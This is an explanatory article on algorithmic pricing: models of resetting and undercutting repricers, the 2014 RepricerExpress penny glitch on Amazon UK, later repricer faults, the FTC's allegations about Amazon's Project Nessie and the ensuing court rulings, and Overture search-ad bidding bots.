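Musolff's model explains the difference. When a resetting program raises its price to $20 and its only rival is an undercutting program, the rival moves to $19.99, and both sellers have a higher price. If there are two undercutting programs, each keeps its price low to undercut the other, and the resetting seller sells nothing at $20 until it lowers its price again.

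In the model, prices stay high only when one program resets and the other undercuts. Two resetting programs end up pricing at cost, just as two undercutters do. One resetting program can always earn more by holding its price just below the point at which the other resets, and the other can then do the same.

The resetting seller in such a pair chooses both the top and the bottom of the cycle. It does best when profit is the same at both ends, because otherwise it could gain by moving one of them. The monopoly price is the price that would earn a single seller the most. If profit falls equally on either side of that price, the cycle is centered on it, so shoppers pay the monopoly price on average and more than that about half the time.

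Suppose that a share *g* of sellers undercut, the rest reset, and they meet in random pairs. A pair is mixed with probability 2*g*(1 − *g*), so the average price is

cost + 2*g*(1 − *g*) × (monopoly price − cost).

With a cost of $10 and a monopoly price of $20, the average price is $11.80 if 90% of sellers undercut and $15 if half do. That is the maximum, because when fewer than half undercut, too many resetting programs are paired with each other. These figures illustrate the mechanism rather than forecast prices, since real markets have more than two sellers and don't pair them at random.

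### Whether resets leave shoppers worse off

An undercutting war costs sellers money but gives shoppers cheaper goods, and the objection to resets is that they take this benefit away. According to an article from the American Antitrust Institute (2025), the lower prices that pricing algorithms produce in real markets soon give way to higher ones. The article adds that no pricing tool could be profitable if it lowered prices in all conditions.

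The second argument is weaker because a tool can pay for itself by taking sales from competitors even while prices fall. In IBM's simulation, the single myoptimal program earned far more than the derivative follower it replaced, although the five sellers together earned 18% less.

Musolff's figures give the first argument more support. A fall of 9.67% followed by a rise of 11.4% leaves the price about 0.6% above where it began. This comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of products, but it suggests that a reset can cancel the whole saving from undercutting. The main reply is that cycling was still rare, and the clear increases came from markets with few serious competitors. Musolff nevertheless warns that cycling and prices could rise significantly even if repricers get no new features.

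Another reply is that resets are not collusion, since nobody has agreed to anything. That may settle the legal question, but it doesn't help shoppers. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) notes that regulators have traditionally relied on finding explicit collusion. Brown and MacKay had already shown in a model that simple rules based on rivals' prices can raise prices even when every seller is competing.

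Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, went further and showed that prices can stay high without either seller threatening the other. One seller ignores its rival and draws its prices from a fixed distribution, while the other uses a program that learns the best response. In an invented example, one buyer per round will pay up to $10 and takes the cheaper offer, and neither seller has costs. Seller A charges $10 in three rounds out of five and $5.50 in the other two. Seller B's program can win every round at $5.49 or three-fifths of them at $9.99, which averages $5.99 a round, so it learns to charge $9.99. A earns $2.20 a round, and the buyer pays $8.19 on average. If both sellers kept undercutting, the price would fall almost to zero.

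Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, objects to the word "collusion" in the original paper's title, because collusion takes two parties and B is doing what any good pricing program should do. Hartline agrees that the resulting prices are not competitive, and thinks regulators would have to act against sellers like A whether they are manipulating the market or just pricing carelessly.

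High prices can also come from programs that are wrong about their market. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the best price under that model. It checks its result against a demand model fitted to the American apartment rental market. IBM's derivative followers, which had the least information and earned the highest profits, were an early hint of this.

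Some theorists think regulators could detect such cases from pricing records. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes auditing each seller's regret, roughly the extra profit it could have made by consistently replacing some of its prices with better ones. In the example, A has a lot of regret, because whenever it charged $10 it lost to $9.99 and $9.98 would have won the sale, while B has almost none. The paper argues that two sellers cannot both pass the audit while keeping prices above the competitive level. Hartline's *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that programs can easily meet a closely related standard and that regulators can check it from data.

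*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites a proof that the market price approaches the competitive level as more sellers join, provided they all use programs that do at least as well in the long run as the best single price would have done. This fits Musolff's finding that resets had less effect in crowded markets, although commercial repricers follow fixed rules and aren't guaranteed to perform that well.

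It is less clear how an audit would treat a repricer that resets to a higher price at night. The reset loses few sales because few people are shopping then, so it would add little to the seller's measured regret. Most of the benefit comes the next morning, when the rival's price is higher, but a test that treats the rival's prices as fixed would not count that benefit.

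## The hour when Amazon sellers' goods cost one penny, 2014

On the evening of Friday 12 December 2014, independent sellers on Amazon's British site found their video games, phones and cosmetics on sale for a penny. They lost money on nearly every sale, unlike the sellers of penny books. All of them used RepricerExpress, repricing software made by Lucid Interactive, a small company in Derry, Northern Ireland.

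### From Friday evening to Monday afternoon

Brendan Doherty, the company's chief executive, told customers that the problem began at about 7 p.m., according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*. Many sellers had already stopped work for the weekend. Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* reports that the staff of Go2Games, a video game retailer, were at their Christmas party and missed it at first. Shoppers noticed sooner, and Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014) reproduces a Twitter post from one who had just bought an incense holder she didn't even need. Others posted links to Go2Games' bargains across the web. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) quotes a seller who complained that stock worth $15,000 had gone within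 40 minutes.

By 8 p.m. the company was sending correct prices again, but the wrong ones stayed on Amazon until new ones replaced them. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) lists the company's emails to customers. At 9:33 p.m. the company wrote that it was still looking for the cause, and at 11:08 p.m. that it was restoring the prices customers had originally imported. Early on Saturday it said it had largely finished doing so for accounts that still had updates enabled. Sellers who had switched off the repricer in alarm presumably had to correct their prices by hand. Some goods could therefore have stayed at a penny for several hours, which would explain why two sellers spoke of losing stock over about two hours.

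Amazon said it canceled the "vast majority" of the orders immediately. Sellers who packed their own goods could cancel any remaining orders, but many kept stock in Amazon's warehouses, which shipped orders automatically. One seller, commenting on an article by ChannelX (2014), said their own packers checked the price on every order but a warehouse could not.

Amazon shipped 220 of Go2Games' orders over the weekend. Stephen Palmer of TV Village contacted Amazon's distribution center on Saturday, but many of his orders had already left, including 59 mobile phones for one customer in Kent, according to *The Making of a Fly*, a Leanpub book chapter on automated pricing named after the textbook. On Sunday Amazon said it was working to stop further shipments. Sellers still saw penny orders going out on Monday afternoon, almost 72 hours after the prices fell, according to *Amazon sellers face financial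 uncertainty after 1p automated pricing glitch*, a Guardian article reprinted by Manchester Digital.

### A price war or one vendor's fault

Fortune reported that the software had "generated a self-reinforcing loop" that repriced goods down to a penny, but gave no source. thinkTRIBE's *What can be learnt from Amazon’s website price glitch* offers a similar explanation, explicitly as a guess, that two shops both trying to be cheapest could race each other down to 1p. Most other reports describe a fault in one company's software that affected its customers all at once.

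The penny price could have come from a price war, as it had with used books, or from a program that wrongly computed a price of zero and listed the goods at a penny instead.

Two programs that take turns undercutting each other by a penny would need about 1,000 rounds to bring a £20 item down to 1p. If each took 90 seconds to react, that would take 50 hours. To reach 1p in one hour at the same speed, each would have to undercut the other by about 17% every time. The company put its speed at 60,000 listings an hour, according to The Irish Times' *Derry firm apologises for role in accidental Amazon price cut*. Even with all of that capacity to itself, a shop with 1,000 listings could have changed each price only 60 times in the hour.

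For a price war to push prices down to a penny, the sellers' price floors would also have had to fail. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* notes that RepricerExpress was never supposed to go below a seller's minimum price, but "somehow, this safeguard was ignored." Undercutting can't explain that, so any account of the evening has to include a software fault.

Even with that fault, two sellers of the same product would have undercut each other down to a penny only if both used RepricerExpress. If one had used another repricer with a working floor, the undercutting would have stopped just below that floor. Stuart Cameron, who sold cosmetics, said his entire inventory sold in under two hours, and another RepricerExpress customer is unlikely to have been competing with him on every item. Separate price wars over cosmetics, televisions and catering supplies are also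 unlikely to have begun in the same hour.

A seller who commented on ChannelX's article said that only a section of their stock was at 1p, mainly on Amazon's German site. A price war could explain this, because it would affect only products with competitors. A fault that reached only some of the price updates could also explain it, and would more easily explain why one country's site had most of the trouble.

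Fortune may also have meant a different kind of loop. Pingoru's *Pricing errors for listings that have the Buy Box* (2018) reproduces an unusually detailed explanation of a later failure at Informed, another repricer. A small code change left a customer's seller ID blank when the program checked who held the Featured Offer. The program didn't recognize its own customer as the holder, so it kept cutting the price to win the Featured Offer that the customer already had. This loop, which needed no rival, affected about 200 users, and each price stopped at the seller's minimum.

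Informed's engineers released the faulty change on 3 April 2018 and heard the first complaint two days later. Their first two fixes failed, and they finished restoring prices on 10 April. RepricerExpress could have had a similar fault, but its price floors would also have had to fail.

Doherty's public statements don't settle the matter. He said that a problem with RepricerExpress had "caused incorrect pricing to be sent to Amazon" and promised to keep investigating, but he didn't mention rivals' prices or undercutting. By Sunday it was still unclear whether the company had found the cause.

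The evidence therefore favors a single fault in the software of the vendor the sellers shared. The sellers were independent, and hardly anyone was watching, but nothing shows that their programs drove prices down by reacting to each other. Rivals' repricers probably did react to the penny offers by dropping to their own price floors, but this would have spread the mistake without lowering the penny prices further.

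Sellers already knew how to exploit repricing programs that followed competitors' price cuts. According to a commenter on ChannelX's article, a seller who had called Jeremy Vine's radio show priced about 1,000 products without a repricer. He lowered his prices so that rivals' programs would follow, then raised them again once those rivals had sold out at low margins.

### Listings, orders and losses

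The largest estimate of the incident's scale came from Feedvisor, a competitor of RepricerExpress. According to Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* (2014), Feedvisor estimated that the fault had affected up to 75 million items and around 2,000 sellers. A day earlier, *Nightmare Amazon-Repricing-Glitch Before Christmas* (Ben-David, 2014), a post on Feedvisor's own blog, had put the number of sellers in the hundreds.

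The 75 million figure would mean an average of 37,500 items per seller, all repriced within an hour. In 2020, after merging with a competitor, the company advertised an average of just over 100 million price changes a day, according to ChannelX's *Repricer.com & RepricerExpress merge to create best-in-class repricing solution* (2020). Seventy-five million in an hour would be 18 times that rate. Feedvisor may have counted every item RepricerExpress's customers had listed, including those whose prices never fell to a penny.

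Nobody published a total for the orders placed. Amazon said only that a "small number" had gone through, so the best evidence comes from individual sellers. The figures for Go2Games' stock and for Pens and Leather, an American seller, come from City A.M.'s *Small businesses make plea to Amazon customers over 1p glitch*. The unnamed seller's figures come from a letter to customers that a reader copied into the comments on ChannelX's article.

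| Seller | Stock affected | Shipped or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Go2Games | £358,000 | £10,990.78 of goods shipped, for £146.59 |
| Kiddymania (fancy dress) | not reported | about £20,000 lost |
| Pens and Leather | about $80,000 | not reported |
| Unnamed seller | £100,000, over 10,000 units | not reported |

Go2Games would have received only £262 if every order had gone through, but Amazon shipped about 3% of the affected stock by value. The loss for a seller like this depended mainly on how much stock Amazon held. Craig Constantinides, who ran Go2Games, said the company could have lost more than £300,000 if it had kept more in Amazon's warehouses.

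The receipts averaged 67p an order, which suggests that buyers of the shipped goods paid more than a penny, probably because some paid for delivery or because some prices had not fallen to a penny. The £10,990.78 presumably values the goods at their normal selling price, so Go2Games could have replaced them for less. But Feedvisor's marketing director, Shmuli Goldberg, said sellers would also have to pay Amazon's shipping fee on such orders.

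Sellers who canceled orders kept their goods but risked damaging their reputations. Amazon scores sellers on cancellations and customer feedback, and Cameron told City A.M. that his account went from "100 per cent excellent to poor in a matter of hours". He expected to lose orders for months. Envy Boutique Outlet received three one-star reviews on the Friday, one from a customer who thought the cancellation was a trick to make shoppers pay more. Another seller told EcommerceBytes that some sellers had already lost the Featured Offer because of bad feedback. Doherty had relayed Amazon's assurance that it would not penalize anyone.

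### Who paid

Amazon waived its fees on canceled orders, but it told sellers to ask the software company about compensation for orders that had gone through. Doherty apologized but offered no compensation in the first days. On 17 December, Go2Games still had no firm answer from either company.

Some sellers appealed to their customers. Go2Games explained what had happened in emails and a blog post, and some buyers returned their goods for a refund. Constantinides said a few had felt "a bit like vultures", while others demanded delivery. The unnamed seller in the table sent a letter that blamed Amazon, gave buyers seven days to return the goods, and threatened to recharge their cards, send debt collectors and report them to the credit agency Experian.

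Sellers had some legal grounds for a claim. In *Amazon sellers seek recovery of financial losses*, the law firm Edwin Coe argues that a contract is void if one side makes a mistake about a term and the other side must have known. That rule might well cover a shopper who bought a phone for a penny, though a seller would have to pursue hundreds of buyers over small sums.

A claim against Lucid Interactive would recover more at once, but its license excluded liability for lost profits and required users to accept that the software might contain errors. Edwin Coe doubted that a court would enforce those terms, and suggested arguing that the company had failed to use reasonable skill and care. Amazon also tried to exclude liability in its terms, but sellers could argue that it had kept shipping penny orders for days after it knew about the problem.

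Cameron hired a lawyer and invited others to join him in legal action against both companies. Norman Younger of Just Catering Supplies said he would sue RepricerExpress even though it was likely to go out of business. Whether any seller recovered money is unknown. RepricerExpress survived, and in 2020 xSellco, the maker of Repricer.com, bought Lucid Interactive and combined the two products.

### Delivery charges that nobody paid

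Later repricer faults often involved delivery charges. A repricer usually compares total prices, including delivery, so it sets the item's price by subtracting the seller's delivery charge from the target total. If the charge in Amazon's data is wrong, the item's price will be wrong too.

In September 2017, users of Informed, a repricing program then called Appeagle, saw unusually high or low item prices. The company's report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Incident involving incorrect shipping prices* (2017), says that engineers stopped repricing for the affected users about six hours after the first complaint. They then found that Amazon's site was showing unusual delivery charges and that buyers were paying them. The program had changed the item prices to keep the totals right with delivery included, so the engineers switched it back on.

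Errors that set prices too low cost sellers money. In a comment under a ChannelX (2019) article about a fault in Amazon's delivery charges, one seller said that Amazon had been sending repricers incorrect prices for weeks. The seller's program would cut an item's price by £5.99, the amount of a premium delivery charge, and correct it 20 minutes later.

A more serious case followed some time after the 2020 merger. Amazon's data began to show delivery charges of £4.49 or £2.99 on goods in its own warehouses, although buyers got free delivery. In *Amazon price bug my fba items selling for 70% cheaper*, Seller_0KUBbLWjYxgEf wrote that business customers had taken all the stock of several products. People who replied used Repricer.com or Informed, and users of a third repricer, BQool, had the same problem. This time the programs came from different vendors but relied on the same faulty data. Seller_12pMeBWoPHK1S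 wrote in *Possible Pricing Error* that Amazon's own button for matching the Featured Offer also produced wrong prices.

The sellers' minimum prices did not protect them, apparently because the programs applied them to the total including delivery. In the thread *Fba items having postage charges added to price*, a BQool user reported over 300 sales, with £6 items selling for 67p. A minimum total of £5.16 would produce that price after the program subtracted £4.49 for delivery.

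Competition could have pushed prices to that point. If one program cut its item price by £4.49, a rival's program would undercut the lower price and then subtract a false charge of its own. Both prices would keep falling until they reached the distorted floors. The sellers' reports don't include enough prices to show whether this happened.

### Amazon's checks on suspicious prices

In 2014, Amazon already had rules for catching pricing errors, but sellers could opt out of them for their whole inventory. The week before the penny sales, Amazon had told British sellers that this option would end on 14 January 2015. They would then have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product, or Amazon would apply its default rules and deactivate any listing whose price looked like an error. Doherty's advice to sellers not to switch off Amazon's alerts suggests that some of his customers had done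 so. A commenter on ChannelX's article thought that setting limits on thousands of listings would take weeks.

Amazon still deactivates listings when it suspects a pricing error. Its *Potential pricing errors offer deactivation notification in Pricing Health* says that the company considers several factors, including its fair pricing policy and the Featured Offer's price. Amazon notifies the seller and, in more serious cases, deactivates the listing. The seller can then review the price on the Pricing Health page, and a new price may reactivate the offer.

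In *What does this mean?*, Seller_wM0nLLkM8WJfx quotes a notice that gives three examples of an error: a price below the seller's minimum, a price above their maximum, and a price significantly higher than recent prices on or off Amazon. Only the first concerns a price that is too low. Amazon may catch other low prices, but a seller who leaves the minimum blank can't count on it. The rules also stop some sales that sellers think are reasonable. This seller had the only offer for a type of yarn, priced it at $10, and lost the listing.

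The minimum price in Amazon's system is separate from the one in the repricer, so it can still work when the repricer's minimum fails. Repricer.com, the successor to RepricerExpress, describes Amazon's limits as a safety net in its help page *Potential pricing errors*. The BQool user with the 67p sales tested an Amazon minimum after losing between £3,000 and £5,000. The user told Seller_7aV9GGKijpErb in *Anyone else have lots and lots of orders last night* that a listing became inactive when its price dropped below the minimum.

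Extreme prices still get through. In the post *Amazon pricing glitch has caused a £50,000+ loss*, a seller describes trying to raise a product's price from £179.99 to £199.99 and finding it listed at £19.99 five minutes later. The seller blamed Amazon's system, though a misplaced decimal point would look the same. Buyers bought all 330 units in about 40 orders, and the seller lost £59,400. In *URGENT*, another seller cut a price from 599 to 10 for one minute and blamed bots that search for pricing errors. Both sellers asked Amazon to cancel the orders, but it did not.

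## Price matching between large retailers and Amazon's Project Nessie

Some large retailers' software matches a rival's price exactly instead of undercutting it. Two programs that match each other cannot push a price down by themselves, but if both match another store's temporary sale, they can keep each other at the sale price indefinitely after the sale ends.

### How a sale price gets locked in

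Suppose stores A and B each copy the lowest price they find at any competitor, while the owner of store C sets its price by hand. All three charge $30 for a blender until C holds a weekend sale at $20.

| | Store A | Store B | Store C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| C starts its sale | $30 | $30 | $20 |
| A and B match it | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| C ends its sale | $20 | $20 | $30 |
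| A and B check prices again | $20 | $20 | $30 |

After the sale, store A's program compares store B's $20 price with store C's $30 price and copies the lower one. Store B's program does the same with A's price. Each store now stays at $20 only because the other does, although neither owner decided to keep the discount.

The loop gain between A and B is 1, so nothing in their rules raises the price again. The price can still fall if C later holds a sale at $18, because A and B will drop to $18 and stay there. If C's owner instead hands control to a matching program after the $20 sale, the program matches A and B and returns C's price to $20.

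If A's program had a price floor of $22, A and B would both settle at $22 once C's sale was over.

The price can rise from $20 to $30 if B runs out of stock. A's program then finds only C's $30 and copies it, and when B restocks, its program finds both competitors at $30 and copies it too. A's owner can also raise the price deliberately, by posting $30 and holding it until B's program reacts. The owner has to suspend A's matching rule in the meantime, because the rule would return A's price to B's $20. Until B follows, A charges $10 more than B and loses sales.

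This only works if B has no cheaper competitor to copy. If C also ran a matching program and charged $20, B and C would keep matching each other at $20 whatever A did. A would then need rivals that copied A's price in particular.

The same method can raise a price that was never too low. Suppose A and B both charge $30 for the blender when C stops selling it. If A raises its price to $33 and holds it there until B follows, both prices stay at $33. The dispute over Amazon's Project Nessie is largely about whether the program freed prices that were locked too low or raised ordinary ones.

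### Amazon, Target and the "promotional spiral"

Former Amazon employees told the Wall Street Journal how price matching could keep prices low after a sale ended. GeekWire's *FTC alleges Amazon tested price increases as part of secret Project Nessie* quotes the Journal's account. Amazon would match a discount at a competitor such as Target, and other competitors would lower their prices too. When Target ended its sale, Amazon and the others stayed at the low price because they were still matching each other. Employees saw this as a "promotional spiral."

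The employees had worked on the algorithm and the pricing team, so they were well placed to know. But the published passage doesn't specify any product or price, how often this happened, or how long the low prices lasted.

GeekWire also cites the journalist Jason Del Rey's book *Winner Sells All*, which describes Amazon's pricing tool repeatedly lowering an item's price to match a competitor's. Insiders called this a "death spiral." Since matching alone can't cause repeated cuts, the competitor must have kept undercutting Amazon.

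The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is suing Amazon over its pricing. According to excerpts in GeekWire's *FTC vs. Amazon filing reveals more claims about Jeff Bezos' alleged role*, the FTC alleges that Jeff Wilke, then head of Amazon's consumer business, conceived an algorithm that never changed prices first and only copied rivals' changes "to the penny, both up and down." The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024) summarizes the allegation that when the store with the lowest price raised it or sold out, Amazon automatically matched the new lowest price, without considering whether staying cheaper would bring in more business.

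The FTC argues that Amazon did this to discourage discounts, since a rival that cuts its price gains few customers if Amazon immediately copies the cut. The FTC cites the online retailer Zulily, which gave up its "Best Price Promise" after a few months. But the alleged rule also makes Amazon's lock-in explanation more plausible, because if Amazon never moved first and a rival was waiting to copy Amazon, neither program would ever raise the price.

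### Amazon's explanation of Nessie

Amazon describes Nessie as a remedy for this problem. Its spokesman Tim Doyle told GeekWire in November 2023 that Amazon had used Nessie to try to stop price matching from producing "unusual outcomes where prices became so low that they were unsustainable." He said the project ran for a few years on a subset of products, didn't work as intended, and had ended several years earlier. Amazon had given the same explanation a month before, when the Nessie allegations were still heavily redacted.

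Doyle did not explain how Nessie was meant to stop such outcomes or how it failed. To undo a locked price, Amazon would have to raise its own price and wait for rivals to follow, as store A does in the example. If they didn't, Amazon would lose sales or have to return to the low price, which is one way the project could have failed.

### What the FTC alleges

The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) describes Nessie as a tool whose only purpose was to raise prices. The FTC alleges that in the early 2010s Amazon tested whether other stores' algorithms were following the prices of goods that Amazon itself sold, and found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price." Nessie then predicted, for each product, how likely the store with the lowest price was to follow an increase. Where the chance was high enough, Amazon stopped its usual price matching and raised its price. Amazon kept the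 new price if the other store followed; otherwise, according to the Wall Street Journal's account of the allegations, Nessie returned the price to normal.

Other stores often took time to react to Amazon's price increases, so Amazon was sometimes more expensive than a competitor. The FTC alleges that Amazon accepted this risk if other stores followed its increases at least 20% of the time.

An invented example shows how such a low success rate could be profitable. Amazon buys an item for $24 and sells 100 a day at $30, for a daily profit of $600. It tries $33 for a day, sells only 40, and makes $360, so the trial costs it $240. If the rival follows, Amazon sells 90 a day at $33 and makes $810, which is $210 a day more than before. If the rival has a one-in-five chance of following, the trials pay for themselves on average when a successful increase lasts six days. Amazon's daily revenue falls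 from $3,000 to $2,970 when the rival follows, even though its profit rises. The FTC alleges that Nessie had the same effect in 2015, reducing Amazon's gross sales revenue but increasing its profit by $363 million.

Nessie appears to have been a large operation, judging by the FTC's other figures, although Amazon allegedly limited and rotated the products it priced this way to avoid a backlash. In April 2018 alone, customers bought more than 8 million items at prices Nessie had set, for almost $194 million. Shoppers viewed Nessie's prices more than 400 million times that year. Amazon estimated that Nessie added over $1 billion to its profit from 2016 to 2018, including $334 million in 2018, of which nearly $57 million came from books.

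If April was a typical month, shoppers spent about $2.3 billion at Nessie's prices in 2018, and the added profit came to about 14 cents per dollar spent. The average price increase would have been larger, because it also had to make up for lost sales. This estimate could be very inaccurate, since Amazon paused Nessie for part of the year and may have counted profit from later sales at prices that Nessie no longer controlled.

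According to the FTC, Amazon normally ran Nessie around the clock but paused it for the holiday season and Prime Day, its annual sale, when the media and shoppers paid more attention to prices. In January 2017 it ran Nessie on twice as many products as before the holidays to recover the profit it had missed. It also broadened the program that year to help close a projected $450 million shortfall in operating profit. Amazon allegedly switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019.

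Amazon last paused Nessie in 2019, which the FTC attributes to regulators' scrutiny, including its own investigation. The FTC alleges that in January 2022, Amazon executive Doug Herrington asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie, perhaps with some new targeting logic."

### Where the two accounts conflict

Amazon and the FTC agree that Nessie dealt with rivals' price matching, that it ran for several years on some of Amazon's products, and that it is not running now. PYMNTS's *Judge Rules FTC Antitrust Lawsuit Against Amazon Can Proceed* reports that Amazon says it stopped in 2019. A tool meant to correct prices that were too low would have had to raise some of them, though Amazon doesn't explicitly say that Nessie raised prices.

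The FTC and Amazon disagree about whether the earlier prices needed correcting. The FTC alleges that Amazon was already making a profit on the products whose prices Nessie raised. If that is true of most of them, it seriously weakens Amazon's explanation but doesn't necessarily disprove it. If the blender in the example costs A $18, A still makes $2 on each sale at the locked price of $20, but that might not cover the cost of its warehouses and staff.

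Price histories would be better evidence than profit totals. They would support Amazon if most increases returned a product from a leftover sale price to its earlier level, and the FTC if most raised the price above its level before any sale. The added profit of over $1 billion could have come from either kind of increase.

Both accounts could be partly true. GeekWire quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that Amazon "also" used Nessie on promotional spirals, which implies it had other uses. Tech Oversight (2023), a campaign group, reposted the Journal's article, including a passage reporting that the algorithm helped Amazon recoup money and improve its margins. Amazon may have built or used the tool to undo locked discounts and then found that it worked on other prices too. The FTC's chronology suggests the opposite order, since it starts with experiments on whether rivals would follow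 a price increase.

Amazon and the FTC disagree more directly about the results. Amazon says the project didn't work as intended, while the FTC alleges that Amazon considered it "an incredible success." Both can be true only if Nessie failed to correct unsustainable prices but made money in some other way, which would hardly help Amazon's case. Amazon also says it scrapped Nessie, while the FTC says Amazon paused it and could restart it at any time. The former employees who spoke to the Journal did not make clear why it stopped.

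### A loop that one owner could steer

Nessie differs from the runaway cases because Amazon was watching how the programs reacted to each other. If the FTC is right, Amazon ran experiments on its rivals' software, estimated how it would respond, and used those estimates to choose products. The sellers of the $23.7 million textbook apparently did none of this. Marketplace sellers who use resets also try to lead their rivals' prices upward, but their programs don't predict how a particular rival will respond.

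The other retailers probably knew much less than Amazon. A store whose program copied Amazon's price increase would have seen only its own rule working normally, and it had little reason to complain because it was earning more on each sale. A retailer that recognized the method could have kept its old price and taken some of Amazon's customers until Amazon lowered its price again.

This control also let Amazon raise a price by an amount shoppers would accept and leave it there. Shoppers bought millions of items at Nessie's prices, whereas nobody bought the textbook at millions of dollars. According to the FTC, those shoppers bore the losses. Its figure of over $1 billion does not include anything they overpaid at the stores that followed Amazon.

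### The FTC's case against Amazon

The Nessie claim is part of a much larger lawsuit. Courthouse News reports that the FTC and 17 states sued in September 2023, and that Vermont and Puerto Rico joined later. They accuse Amazon of protecting monopolies, partly by penalizing sellers who charge less on other sites. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) describes the FTC's claim that since 2015 Amazon has disqualified a seller from the Featured Offer when Amazon finds a lower price elsewhere. According to the FTC, nearly 98% of purchases on Amazon go through the buttons attached to that offer. A seller that charges $30 on Amazon and $27 on its own site would have a strong reason to raise the $27 price. The plaintiffs say Amazon's pricing rules cost American shoppers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules are about customer trust.

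Nessie is legally harder to challenge because Amazon had no agreement with the stores that matched its prices. The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and covers more conduct than the main antitrust laws. Amazon asked Judge John Chun to dismiss the claim. It argued that a court could not decide by itself that a new kind of conduct was unfair, that a company may lawfully set prices that others choose to match, and that the claim came too late because Nessie was no longer in use.

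Chun rejected all three arguments in September 2024. On timing, he found that Amazon's alleged switching of Nessie on and off showed it was able and willing to use the system again. On price matching, he applied a standard from *Ethyl*, a 1984 appeals court decision. Under that standard, parallel pricing without an agreement can be unfair only if there is some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason. He decided that the FTC had alleged an anticompetitive purpose. At this stage he had to assume that the FTC's factual claims were true, so he did not decide whether they were.

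The law firm BCLP says in *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts* that this is the first time in over 40 years that a federal court has upheld a claim based on Section 5 alone. Amazon's explanation also matters to the outcome under the *Ethyl* standard. Undoing a locked discount would presumably count as a legitimate business reason, while raising ordinary prices because rivals will follow might not.

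New Jersey and Pennsylvania were less successful with claims about Nessie under their consumer protection laws. Chun permanently dismissed these claims in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Counts XIV, XV, and XIX* (2025). He called Nessie "a predictive pricing tool rather than an agreement" and found that Amazon had no duty to tell shoppers about it. He also noted that New Jersey had not alleged drastic price increases, and that shoppers could buy from another store at the same price or less. He accepted that they might not find a lower price because other stores matched Amazon's, but attributed this to market forces. The FTC sees that matching as the harm, and the ruling did not affect its claim.

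Chun first moved the FTC's trial against Amazon from October 2026 to 9 February 2027, according to MLex's *Amazon loses bid to keep October 2026 trial date*, and then to 29 March, according to its *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). The date could move again. California's separate price-fixing case against Amazon was expected to reach trial in January 2027, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon* (2026). Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that a California judge has since called that start unrealistic, and that Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether to delay the federal trial too.

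As of early December 2026, the March date has not changed. Rhodes reports that both sides filed major pretrial requests on 16 October and answered each other's on 25 November, and that replies are due on 23 December. These filings will help determine which claims and expert evidence reach the trial in Seattle, where Chun will decide the case without a jury.

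## Search-ad bidding bots at Overture, 2002 to 2005

Advertisers competing for the top place in search results try to bid slightly more than their rivals, so their software pushes bids up, whereas sellers in a price war push prices down. The best records of this come from Overture, which sold the ads beside search results on Yahoo, MSN and other sites. Its advertisers' programs raised bids in tiny steps for hours, dropped them suddenly, and started again.

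### A first-price auction with visible bids

Overture had more than 80,000 advertisers and 2.2 billion paid clicks in 2002, at an average price of about $0.35 per click, according to its annual report for that year (*Form 10-K*, 2003). An advertiser chose a search term and bid an amount per click. Overture listed the ads in order of their bids and charged each advertiser its own bid for each click, an arrangement known as a first-price auction. Search Engine Watch (2002) gives the example of three travel sites that bid $0.48, $0.49 and $0.50. The auction never closed, so the site at $0.49 could take first place at any time by bidding $0.51.

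Advertisers could see each other's bids, so they knew exactly what each position would cost. Position mattered a lot because Yahoo and MSN usually showed only the top three to five listings.

Advertisers also had a reason to cut their bids. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Overture’s Dominance of Industry Faces Big Threats* describes a search for "auto insurance" in which GMAC Insurance paid $5.58 a click for second place, when $3.08 would have kept it ahead of Esurance, which paid $3.07 for third.

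Checking for such gaps by hand took time, and some advertisers had thousands of listings. Several companies sold software to do it. In redzone's forum thread *Auto bidding coming to Overture* (2002), users reported that these outside tools could change a bid only six times a day, and that some approved tools had just received permission for 24 changes, at least 30 minutes apart. In late June 2002 Overture added its own autobidder, Auto Bidding.

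*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) describes the rules such a program followed. The advertiser entered the most it would pay for a click. The program then raised the bid one cent at a time to reach the highest place it could within that maximum. If it could hold the same place for less, it cut the bid to one cent above the next bidder's. An advertiser in first place at $0.80, with the next bid at $0.60, would drop to $0.61.

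### One climb and one drop

Edelman and Ostrovsky give an example in which two advertisers follow these rules. A click is worth $0.60 to advertiser A and $0.80 to advertiser B, and the minimum bid is $0.05.

| | A's bid | B's bid | In first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bids its full value and B outbids it | $0.60 | $0.61 | B |
| A can't win, so it drops to the minimum | $0.05 | $0.61 | B |
| B drops to one cent above A | $0.05 | $0.06 | B |
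| A outbids B | $0.07 | $0.06 | A |
| B outbids A | $0.07 | $0.08 | B |
| 50 more one-cent steps | $0.57 | $0.58 | B |
| A outbids B | $0.59 | $0.58 | A |
| B outbids A | $0.59 | $0.60 | B |
| A drops to the minimum again | $0.05 | $0.60 | B |

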